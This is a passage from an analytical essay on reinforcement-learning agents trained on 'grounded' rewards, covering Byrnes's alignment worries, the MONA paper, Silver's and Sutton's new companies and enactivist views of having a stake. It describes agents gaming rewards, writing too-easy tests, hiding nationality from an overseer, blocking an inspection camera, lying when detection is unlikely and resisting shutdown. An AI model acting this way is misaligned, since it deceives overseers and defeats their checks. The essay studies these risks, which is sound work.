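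It also applies less well to the essay's agents than to simpler ones. Turner was writing mainly about methods that directly strengthen the behaviour that preceded a reward, but the essay's agents would also plan ahead using a world model. If the world model predicts that a picture raises the count, the agent will rank a plan to use one highly, even if it has never tried it.

### Why an agent might not care about people

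Byrnes thinks people find his fourth premise, that nothing makes the agent care, hard to believe because of their experience with other people and with chatbots. He asks readers to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but would have a reason to queue only if she already wanted one. Understanding Ahmed's feelings would not make her care about him, since hunters and soldiers also use their understanding of other minds to kill. Byrnes thinks most people care because the brain's reward function includes innate drives towards empathy and following norms. A reward based on heart rate, sales or carbon dioxide levels does not include these drives.

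Language models behave decently for a different reason. In their initial training they learn to predict the next piece of human text, and those predictions become their output, so they tend to do what people in similar text did. Byrnes contrasts this with human imitation, which depends on a motive. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person she admires does it, or avoid it because a person she despises does. Language models need no such motive. Since kindness in human text usually isn't the first step of a scheme, he thinks people can mostly take a chatbot's kindness at face value, with some caveats.

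He develops the contrast in *Foom & Doom 2*, a post from June 2025, using figures he admits are partly made up. A network with random settings might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Imitating human text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30 per cent. Imitation therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the two later stages together multiply it by only 300. On this view, a model's character also comes mainly from human text. Training on ratings removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that will end when a better opportunity comes along, because they look the same to raters. Training on success at tasks then reinforces whatever works, which may include deceit.

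How much of this applies to Silver and Sutton's agents depends on how much the agents learn from human data before they start learning by trial and error. Byrnes treats them as learning almost everything through reinforcement, but Silver and Sutton write that they would learn "predominantly" from experience, which allows for some human data. AlphaProof trained on a lot of human text and code before any trial and error. An agent that began as a language model might keep some of the decency it had copied from people, though nobody knows how much would remain after years of training on sales or exam results. The experiments on cheating at coding tasks give mixed evidence, since the cheating spread to other misbehaviour in some models and hardly at all in others.

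### A prediction about dishonest models

Readers of Byrnes's April 2025 post asked how his argument applied to the models of the time. One pointed to signs of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Byrnes expected the debugging loop to fix this. He called o3's dishonesty a minor problem in the training setup that the big companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas", though he asked whether he was missing something.

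This prediction has held up badly. METR reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol fourteen months later, and the Hugging Face hack followed the next month. Companies may have reduced kinds of dishonesty other than cheating on evaluations, but they clearly did not find a quick and complete fix.

Byrnes had already become more cautious by June 2025. In *Foom & Doom 2* he cited reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He still expected companies to fix the faulty training environments that had rewarded cheating. But he now described a tradeoff in which developers get more competence by accepting more scheming, and he said he did not know whether they could eliminate the added scheming.

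The commenter drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same problem. If reward hacking is hard to remove, it may also limit what agents can do, because an agent that earns its reward with fake research papers never learns to do real research. Companies would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could build anything very powerful.

Byrnes replied that a person with a reward button could get round this by telling the agent to earn a billion dollars and pressing the button only after the money has arrived, a waiting period has passed and checks have found nothing wrong. People can judge results without understanding how they came about, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards might become very capable and profitable without caring about anyone. Byrnes expects the method to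 work until the agent can seize the button. He thinks it would be no use for alignment research, because wrong arguments can persuade people to press the button for a solution that does not work.

This example shows that grounded reward can help without solving the alignment problem. The person gives the reward after seeing the consequences, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Waiting and checking would catch many of the tricks that fooled the users who gave immediate ratings, but neither gives the agent a reason not to tamper with the button.

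### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

If the danger comes from agents that plan far ahead to get more reward, developers could train them not to. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a paper from January 2025. Silver and Sutton thank one of its authors, Rohin Shah, for comments on their essay.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the discounted total of the rewards that follow. MONA trains the action at step t to increase only the immediate reward plus an approval score, A:

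Rₜ + Aₜ

An overseer, who may be a person or another model, bases the approval score on how useful the action looks for the future. Rewards from later steps don't affect the training of earlier ones. The agent can still learn to take a step whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see that it is a good idea.

Suppose the factory agent puts up a partition that blocks an inspection camera and then overproduces. In ordinary training, the reward for overproduction also makes the agent more likely to build the partition again. With MONA, the reward for building the partition depends only on the overseer's approval. She does not need to work out what the partition is for. If she sees no good reason for it, she gives it a low score and the agent learns not to build it.

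Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, but MONA did not. In the second, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loans, but the reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to include the nationality in its summary in a hidden form, and MONA prevented this.

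The remaining experiment resembled the factory example. An agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would stop it. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with a box and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one. In each setting, the ordinarily trained agent earned more of the reward as written, but the MONA agent did better at what the researchers wanted.

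The researchers built these loopholes into small tasks, so the results show that the method can work but not that it would control a powerful agent over months. MONA also does not stop a trick that earns a reward within a single step, such as holding a picture in front of the camera.

MONA is nearly the reverse of grounded reward, because the overseer judges an action before its long-term consequences are known. It therefore brings back the limit that human judgment places on an agent, which Silver and Sutton want to remove. Sutton often points to discoveries that human judges would have missed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he cited "move 37" from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol as an example of what experience can achieve. Expert commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move might be a mistake, so an agent trained on experts'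 approval of each move would probably have learned to avoid it.

The loss would be small on tasks where people can forecast well, but it could be large in drug discovery, one of the fields where Silver and Sutton expect the greatest benefits. Developers could reduce the loss by treating a longer stretch of work as a single step. This would give the agent more room to discover something its overseer could not have foreseen, but also to find a trick.

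### Looking for a reward that makes an agent care

Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and has continued to look for a better reward function. In December 2025, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he pointed out how much can depend on a few lines of code. If AlphaZero receives +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, it learns to win. With the signs swapped, the same program becomes extremely good at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He calls Silver and Sutton's treatment of the question "cursory and flawed", but credits them with making a proposal, which most researchers in the field have not done.

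One of his examples shows a weakness in their plan for correction. A reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice penalising an agent for lying is the same as penalising it for getting caught. Suppose a false report gains the factory agent 10 points but loses it 50 if someone notices. If people catch 30 per cent of false reports, the average penalty is 15 points and the agent scores higher by being honest. If it learns to write false reports that people catch only 10 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 5 points and it scores higher by lying. Silver and Sutton want "indications of human concern" to trigger a change in the reward. An agent can prevent those indications by doing less harm or by making the harm harder to notice.

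A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, again cites human social instincts as a sign that a suitable reward function exists. Nobody yet knows how to write these instincts as code, and Byrnes's theories about how they work in the brain still need experimental data. A commenter on the post notes that an agent trained on even a perfect reward function could still learn the wrong goal.

Byrnes still held this view in February 2026, when he published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In it, he tells an imaginary optimist that, unless someone invents new techniques, he expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it. The optimist objects that people and language models are both evidence against this. An interviewer had similar doubts in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, having been surprised that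 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and easy to correct.

Byrnes tries to explain such cases by distinguishing imitation from reinforcement. In July 2026 he published one post arguing that language models were still "mostly powered by imitative learning" and another calling reinforcement learning and search a "terrifying" way to build general intelligence. If the distinction is right, friendly chatbots are only weak evidence against his prediction, but the prediction is also hard to test until someone builds the kind of agent he is worried about. A capable agent that had learned almost entirely from grounded rewards, and still treated people well when it had nothing to gain, would be strong evidence against him, though developers would still have to rule out that it was hiding its aims.

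### Sutton on control and cooperation

Silver has supported the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton is much less worried. He replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether AIs are really threatening people when "they don't even exist yet", and suggests that people may be treating AI as an unfamiliar "other" and assuming it will not cooperate. Byrnes replies that Sutton readily predicts what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and could predict their motives in the same way. This is a fair criticism, since "Era of Experience" itself makes confident predictions about agents that nobody has built.

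Sutton's alternative to control is "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He recommended it at a 2025 conference in Edmonton, where he also criticised fear-driven attempts to regulate AI, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He told the audience to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government page, he considers such cooperation more sustainable and robust than a common purpose, and blames public fear partly on the politicisation of AI.

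Sutton does not think people should keep control of advanced AI forever. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 event that granting such agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, was inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority governs humanity and could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power.

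These views are hard to combine with the essay's answer to the paperclip problem. People can correct a factory's reward function only if they have authority over the agent's goals and enough power to change them. In Sutton's decentralised cooperation, each side keeps its own goals and cooperates because it benefits. An agent that wants paperclips and no longer needs people's help may gain nothing from cooperating with them.

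Byrnes makes a similar point about Europeans who arrived in the Americas. They could have benefited from trading with Native Americans, but many gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. By contrast, working people support their retired parents and keep pets because they care about them, even though they don't profit from it. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship. Byrnes wants people to try to build a superintelligence that cares about them. Sutton has said he does not want humanity to die out, and Byrnes accepts this.

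The comparison shows that cooperation can collapse when one side becomes much stronger, though not that it always does. Sutton's proposal is most convincing for a world with many agents of similar strength, where other agents would oppose a factory that took the resources they needed. Bostrom's example assumes a single agent that nobody can resist. Even in a world with many agents, those strong enough to stop the factory would protect people only if they cared about people or had something to gain from them.

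## The authors' two companies: learning in simulation or in the world

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company since they wrote the essay. Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sutton started Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. Both companies aim to build agents that learn continually from experience. Ineffable expects at least some of that experience to come from simulation, while Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. For an agent looking for a stronger alloy, the choice between simulation and the world determines whether its reward is based on a strength calculated from equations or one measured by a machine that pulls metal apart.

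### A world built to teach

Ineffable aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge people don't yet have. In NVIDIA's announcement that it is working with Ineffable on computing hardware, Silver says that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know, and that the harder problem is building systems that find things out for themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe.

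Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will use no pre-training or human data and will learn only from the consequences of its actions, "in a world built to teach it". This plan is more radical than AlphaProof, which started from human code, mathematics and proofs. They hope the superlearner will one day design new materials and medicines. Their firm, Sequoia Capital, co-led the funding round, so they have an interest in the plan's success.

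NVIDIA also expects a shift towards models that learn "through simulation and experience". The job board Fast AI Jobs lists an engineering post at Ineffable called *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. Three of the six cofounders who had joined the company by September 2026 had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the computer game StarCraft II. None of this shows how much of the training will happen in simulation or what the simulated worlds will contain. Silver was referring to computing infrastructure, not a simulated world, when he said that Ineffable is building an "environment" for first contact with superintelligence (UKTN, 2026).

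Huang and Lin cite Silver's earlier work on Go as evidence for the plan. They say that removing human games from the training raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. At that gap, the weaker player would expect to win about one game in 1,800. The comparison overstates the effect of removing human games, because the newer program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network design. Go is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, so a strategy that wins in training also wins in a real match. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, June 2026) described Ineffable as having no product.

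### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Oak Lab starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations.

Suppose a laboratory furnace runs 20 degrees too hot in winter and 20 degrees too cold in summer, and an agent can store only one correction. The best fixed correction is zero, which is wrong by 20 degrees all year. An agent that keeps adjusting its correction is nearly right except for a short time after each change. A larger agent could learn the seasonal pattern, but a worn heater or a new supplier would then cause errors it hadn't learned to correct. If the hypothesis is right, there will always be something the agent has no room to store, so it should never stop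 learning.

Researchers often study this idea by limiting an agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 conference paper, objects that such limits can be ad hoc and reduce the benefit of making an agent larger. It instead considers an agent that is part of its own environment and is therefore limited, whatever its capacity. Intuitively, a complete model of the laboratory would have to include the agent's own computer and the model running on it.

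The hypothesis implies that every simulator leaves out some details of the world, but those details may not matter to the task. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in a simulation where it kept varying details such as friction and the size of the cube. The skill carried over to a real hand even though the simulation did not match the world exactly.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The term usually means program-generated examples used to train a model. An agent acting in a simulator also produces artificial data, so the criticism might extend to Ineffable's plan, but Sequoia Capital's summary does not link it to Ineffable. The remark is not enough to infer a quarrel between Silver and Sutton.

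In continual learning, a network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent might learn from a complaint not to overheat the furnace, then forget this while learning about a different alloy. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few little-used units. That is a strong claim, because a network that remains able to learn can still forget what it learned before.

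### Two ways to measure an alloy

In a simulator, the designers choose both the rules of the world and the reward signal. They choose equations for how atoms attract each other and how a crack spreads, and the program uses these to calculate the alloy's strength. In a laboratory, someone melts the metal, shapes a sample and pulls it until it breaks, and nobody has to write rules for how the crack spreads. But in both settings somebody decides to reward strength, so a strong but poisonous alloy would earn a high reward.

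The two readings go wrong in different ways. If s is the alloy's real strength, then:

simulated reading = s + b

laboratory reading = s + e

Here b is the simulator's error for that alloy, which is the same each time anyone runs the calculation. The laboratory error, e, varies from test to test because of small flaws in the metal or the way the machine grips it. Averaging nine tests cuts the typical size of e to a third, but requires nine samples, since each test destroys one. Running the simulation nine times gives the same wrong answer nine times. (A badly calibrated testing machine would also make the same error every time, but the laboratory can check it against a metal of known strength.)

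Simulation is much faster. If a calculation takes a minute and a sample takes two days to make and test, one computer can assess 10,000 alloys in a week, while one laboratory testing them one after another would take about 55 years.

The simulator's speed also makes its errors more dangerous, because an agent that searches many alloys for the highest reading tends to find ones whose strength the simulator overestimates. Suppose the alloys' real strengths average 500 megapascals (MPa) and typically differ from that average by 50 MPa. The simulator's errors are typically 50 MPa, and the laboratory's are 10 MPa. The table shows what an agent could expect from three searches if strengths and errors follow bell curves and are unrelated.

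| Search | Reading for the best alloy | Its real strength |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate 10,000 alloys | 770 MPa | 635 MPa |
| Test 100 random alloys in the laboratory | 630 MPa | 625 MPa |
| Simulate 10,000, then test the best 100 | 695 MPa | 685 MPa |

The simulator overestimates the strength of its best alloy by 135 MPa, but that alloy is still slightly stronger than the best one from the laboratory search. For this task, using both methods gives a clearly better result than using either alone. A developer who relies on simulation alone should distrust the highest scores most.

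Searching more alloys would increase the overestimate, to nearly 190 MPa with ten million simulated alloys. The real strength would still improve in this example, because the errors are no larger for unusual alloys than for ordinary ones. In practice, an agent free to invent alloys could find one for which the equations no longer hold, and which is strong only in the simulation. This would be specification gaming, though the agent would not need to tamper with anything.

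A laboratory agent has fewer chances to fool equations, but it has more ways to cause lasting damage. An agent exploring furnace settings in simulation can melt the furnace and start again a second later. In the laboratory, the same experiment could injure someone or stop work for months. The agent therefore has to avoid some experiments before it knows exactly how dangerous they are, which slows learning further. (Whether a failure that ends in a reset could matter to the agent itself is a separate question.)

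### Oak Lab's first result

Noisy measurements make it hard for an agent to tell what caused a good result. Oak Lab's first research post addresses this problem, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Sutton and Javed compared NetworkIDBD with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network. SGD changes each of the network's weights a little after every error, including weights on inputs unrelated to the result.

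The idea behind the new method is easiest to see in a simple predictor, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. After an error δ, the learning rule changes the weight on input i as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input's value, and αᵢ is the step size, which controls how much the weight changes. Suppose an agent predicts an alloy's strength from the furnace temperature and the humidity in a storeroom, and the humidity has no effect on strength. A sample is 10 MPa stronger than the agent predicted, and both inputs have the value 1. With a step size of 0.1 for both, each weight rises by 1, so the agent gives the humidity as much credit as the temperature.

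IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's, learns a separate step size for each weight. The step size grows when recent corrections to the weight mostly point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. After many samples, the step size might be 0.2 for temperature and 0.001 for humidity, so the same error would change the weights by 2 and 0.01. NetworkIDBD extends the idea to neural networks. In Sutton and Javed's tests, it learned the real pattern while SGD fit the noise.

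This result about prediction would help an agent learn from real measurements. The agent could use it to work out which furnace settings make strong alloys, but also which messages persuade an examiner to raise a mark.

Oak Lab's methods also learn one step at a time, without storing or replaying old data. The company believes this will greatly reduce energy use, and its long-term aim is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Saving energy this way makes sense when experience is plentiful. In the alloy laboratory, where each sample takes two days, it might be better to store every result and learn from it repeatedly, even if that takes more computation.

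### Where the rewards would come from

Partners and the press have described both companies' plans without identifying the signals either company will reward. NVIDIA says Ineffable's system will act, observe, score and update in a loop, but doesn't explain how the system will calculate the score. Kahn's article describes reinforcement learning in general as maximising a reward that "the person training the model establishes". If Ineffable's researchers set the reward and also build the simulated world, they will decide both what can happen to the agent and which of those events count as success.

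Sutton has described his approach in more detail in a talk called *The Oak Architecture*. Its abstract proposes an agent that keeps learning, builds a model of the world and plans with it. Each weight in the agent has its own learned step size, as in NetworkIDBD. The blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 version of the talk list the main steps. The agent learns to maximise reward. It also invents features that describe its situation, ranks them and sets itself a subproblem for each of the best ones. It learns to solve the subproblems, predicts what its solutions will do, and plans with those predictions.

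An agent designing alloys might notice that a uniform grain in the metal is useful, and practise producing one before it knows which alloy will need it. The agent would be setting its own intermediate goals, but the list starts from a main reward that is already set. If someone rewards strength alone, those goals will help the agent pursue strength more efficiently.

In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He wants agents that generate variations, evaluate them and select the best ones themselves. His criticism is less convincing when a language model is connected to a checker such as Lean, which can evaluate the model's proofs. An agent that designs alloys and judges them itself still needs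 outside evidence, such as a broken sample, to show when its judgement is wrong.

### How far Silver has moved from the essay

Silver and Sutton count a materials simulator as a source of grounded reward, so training in simulation is consistent with their essay, though most of its examples come from the real world. Ineffable would need simulated worlds much richer than Go or StarCraft to get past the limits that Silver and Sutton saw in the era of simulation.

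Reports on the essay can make the two companies' plans sound more alike than they are. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the essay's vision as centred on "simulations" that let agents predict the consequences of their actions. These simulations are the agent's own world models, which it corrects when a prediction fails. A training simulator, by contrast, supplies the agent's experience, so an agent that never leaves it cannot discover the simulator's mistakes.

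The larger departure from the essay is the absence of human data. The essay allowed for some human data and relied on users' feedback to correct a bad reward function. Ineffable could still add feedback later, when its system starts working for people. But if Huang and Lin describe the plan accurately, the system will by then have learned a great deal without people's approval or complaints affecting its reward.

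### Safety in a simulator and outside it

The agent Ineffable plans to build is closer to the kind Byrnes fears than the one the essay describes, because a superlearner trained without human data would have no human kindness to imitate. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Huang and Lin's article discusses how to make such a system safe, although Silver worries more than Sutton does about the risk of extinction from AI.

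Simulation gives developers a safer place to look for mistakes. They could run the paperclip factory a thousand times with different reward functions and discard those that led the agent to hide its output, without harming any real neighbours. Singh and colleagues carried out this kind of search with their hungry and thirsty agents. However, the simulated inspectors would catch only the tricks their designers had equipped them to notice. An agent that could tell the simulation from the real factory might also behave well only in the simulation.

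An agent that keeps learning after its release creates a different problem, because its behavior can change after it has been tested. A company might approve an assistant in January, and by June the assistant might have learned to flatter its user. The company could restore the January version, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT, but the user would lose everything useful the assistant had learned since January.

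## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: what it is to have something at stake

When a company restores an earlier version of an assistant, whether the assistant itself loses anything depends on what makes an outcome good or bad for the system that produces it. Enactivism, a school of philosophy and cognitive science that explains minds by how living bodies interact with their surroundings, has a detailed answer. Its standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

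Many bacteria swim roughly straight for a second or so, tumble, and set off again in a random direction. A bacterium waits longer before tumbling if the sugar around it has been getting more concentrated. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away, so it drifts up the gradient. An engineer could build a tiny robot with a sugar sensor that swam the same way. A reinforcement learning researcher could describe both as agents whose reward is a rise in concentration.

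Enactivists think this description misses a difference. The bacterium breaks the sugar down for energy and building material, and dies if it goes too long without food. The robot runs on a battery and only measures the sugar. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes an earlier statement by Varela, a biologist and one of the founders of enactivism, that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims up the gradient and uses the molecule to keep itself going. A chemist could list every property of the sucrose molecule without learning that it is food, because that depends on whether some organism can live on it.

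### From Kant's organisms to Jonas's metabolism

The argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 compared organisms with artefacts. A watch serves the purpose of people who want to know the time, and it cannot make or repair its own wheels. In a tree, the leaves feed the roots and the roots supply the leaves, so each part exists because of the others and for their sake. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose and described it as "both cause and effect of itself". But he thought that human minds have to see organisms as having purposes and cannot find out whether they really do.

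The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Weber and Varela quote at length, thought the purposes are real and that metabolism explains them. A stone persists by keeping the same matter, but an organism constantly replaces its matter and stays alive only while it does so. Jonas saw freedom in this, because the organism doesn't depend on any particular molecules, and need, because it must always find more. He concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement, because it exists only through what it does.

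Electricity also flows through a computer, but the computer does not use it to rebuild its chips. The chips will still be there a year after someone switches the computer off, whereas a cell that stops metabolizing soon falls apart. Philosophers in this tradition call the cell's condition precariousness, meaning that a system stops existing unless its own activity keeps it going. Precariousness is different from fragility, since a wine glass breaks easily but can sit in a cupboard for a century without doing anything.

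Jonas also thought that people can recognise purpose in other organisms because they know from their own case what it is to want to go on living: "life can only be known by life". This is the weakest part of his argument. A person's wish to live involves a brain, memories and plans, which a bacterium lacks, so the wish is poor evidence about what happens in a single cell.

Weber and Varela therefore look for support in biology. In Chile in the early 1970s, Varela and Humberto Maturana developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. They described a living system as a network of processes whose products regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism uses, so if either fails, the other does too.

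For Weber and Varela, this circle gives the cell a point of view, in the limited sense that things can help or harm it. They distinguish a cell's environment, which is everything that affects it physically, from its world, which is the environment as it bears on the cell's survival. The robot and the bacterium would share an environment if they were in the same drop of water, but only the bacterium would have a world.

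### Why self-production is not enough

A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone does not explain how conditions, such as the amount of food, could be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo addressed this problem in a 2005 paper, *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, which most later enactivists have followed.

Suppose a cell has a reserve of 100 units of energy, uses 2 units a minute and dies when the reserve reaches zero. It will live for 100 minutes in a spot where it takes in 1 unit a minute, and for 1,000 minutes in a spot where it takes in 1.9. An observer can see that the richer spot is better for the cell. But if the cell behaves the same way in both spots until its energy runs out, the difference between better and worse doesn't affect what it does.

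Di Paolo solved this by adding a condition he called adaptivity. As Thompson (2011) summarises it, an adaptive system can monitor and regulate its self-production according to whether conditions are getting better or worse. An adaptive cell in the poorer spot would register the shortage and swim away while it still had the energy. Thompson, a philosopher who has developed the enactive approach for decades, concludes that self-production alone is not enough even for something to count as living.

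Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the rest of the metabolism. In a swimming bacterium, this subsystem consists of the proteins that detect sugar and control tumbling. Because these proteins are partly independent, they can steer the bacterium wrongly. In 1969, for example, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use, including fucose, a close relative of the sugar galactose.

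Adler found that the bacterium's sensors respond to fucose, which merely resembles food. This is similar to an agent gaming its reward, but a cell that stayed with the fucose and found nothing else to eat would starve, whatever its sensors detected. Nobody has to decide that fucose doesn't count as food, whereas a person has to decide that the extra steps don't count when a fitness tracker is put on a paint shaker.

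### Three tests

This account suggests three questions to ask about any system that appears to succeed or fail:

- **Who or what sets the standard of success?** Kant's comparison makes this question important, because a watch keeps good or bad time only by its users' standard.
- **What does failure do to the system?** For Jonas, an organism's needs are real because it perishes if they go unmet.
- **Does the system's activity sustain the system that acts?** A cell feeds itself by swimming, and adaptivity lets it swim differently when it is running short.

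The table applies these tests to the bacterium and to three of the systems that Silver and Sutton's proposal covers.

| System | What sets the standard | What failure does to the system | Does its activity sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | What it needs to keep its metabolism going | It starves and falls apart | Yes |
| Proof checker, with AlphaProof | The rules of logic and the people who choose the theorems | The attempt ends without a proof and another begins | No |
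| Fitness assistant | The user's goal and the developers' design | Its reward falls and training changes its advice | No |
| Agent rewarded by profit | Whoever chose profit as the reward | Its reward falls and its owner may switch it off | Only if its owner spends the profit on running it |

Lean applies the strictest check in the table, but that strictness does not give it or AlphaProof a stake. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic, which looks a little like a cell using up energy, but the program does not need points to run, and it runs as well with a score of −10,000 as with a score of −10.

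The fitness assistant is easier to mistake for a system with needs, because its reward depends on a living body. If the user's resting heart rate rises for a year, she may be in danger, while the assistant only gets a lower reward. The reward can even rise as the user dies, as in Hannah Fry's example of a resting heart rate that falls to zero. The user is the one with something at stake, and the reward signal gives the assistant information about it.

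The agent rewarded by profit comes closest to the bacterium. Suppose it earns $50 a day, its computing costs $30, and its owner will close it if it stops covering its costs. Its work then pays for the computing it needs to keep working. The owner could still close it while it is profitable, but an employee's dinner also depends on someone else's decision to pay her. A more important difference from the bacterium is that the owner can save the agent's weights, switch it off for a year and restart it where it stopped. Some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, so a long pause doesn't by itself rule out a stake. But an active bacterium has to keep feeding or die, while a saved agent can wait indefinitely without doing anything.

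The agent also differs from a bacterium in that its designer can decide what counts as success for it. If the owner reversed the sign of the reward, the agent would learn to lose money just as skilfully. Nothing in the agent would make this a mistake, even if the losses led the owner to shut it down. If a mutation reversed a bacterium's response to sugar, the bacterium would swim away from its food and could starve, and starving would be bad for it whatever anyone called success.

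The paperclip agent that hides its output from its developers protects itself only because it can make more paperclips that way, and it would shut down if doing so would produce more. By contrast, in the enactive account, sugar matters to the bacterium because the cell's survival depends on it. An agent can therefore resist being switched off strongly, and so seem to pass the test of sustaining itself, without having anything at stake in this sense.

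### Sutton on reward and goals

Sutton thinks the important difference between systems is whether they have goals. "Having a goal is the essence of intelligence," he told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview. Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a substantive goal because predicting tokens doesn't change the world they come from. He argued that nothing defines the right thing for a model to say when it talks to someone. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about what to do against what happens.

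Sutton made the same case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026). He cited the psychologist William James, who thought of a mind as something that reaches its ends by varying its means. Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. He said that developers train language models to act as people do, and that without a reward signal the models cannot judge whether an action was good.

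This is a fair description of training on human text, but it leaves out much of how companies now build their models. The coding models that learned to cheat on tests had a reward signal, and they adapted their behaviour to it effectively. Patel raised a similar objection about models that solve Olympiad problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and added that someone in a sense gives it that goal.

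Patel also asked what the reward should be for a general agent. Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". For a chess player it might be winning, and for a squirrel it might involve getting nuts. He said that an animal's reward is, in general, to avoid pain and gain pleasure, and that he would add a component for understanding its environment better. An enactivist could agree about chess, since a programmer can reward a program for losing and it will play to lose. But a squirrel's reward can't be arbitrary in the same way, because a squirrel whose brain rewarded it for avoiding food would soon starve.

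A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought Sutton had confused intelligence with life. In the commenter's view, bacteria are alive and have goals but are not intelligent, while language models are intelligent but not alive. The commenter added that an intelligent system's goals need not be its own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. This does not refute Sutton's claim that intelligence requires a goal, but it does show that the claim doesn't specify whose goal it must be.

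### Whose evaluation, and whose standard

Sutton and Banafsheh Rafiee take up the missing question in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026. The paper recommends that AI researchers borrow more from enactive thought. It presents no experiments, and Rafiee and Sutton say they are comparing the structure of the two fields without claiming that they are equivalent. They discuss four enactive ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy and embodiment.

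Under autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions. Can an agent evaluate its own behaviour? And do the criteria for success come from the agent or from outside? They compare several kinds of system:

- In supervised learning, a person supplies the correct answers, so the system neither evaluates itself nor sets the standard.
- A classical planning program can check whether it has reached its goal, but usually gets only a yes or a no, and people specify the goal.
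- A control system such as a thermostat can tell at each moment how far it is from its target, which people also set.
- A reinforcement learning agent can assess a whole course of action by what it leads to, including effects that come much later.

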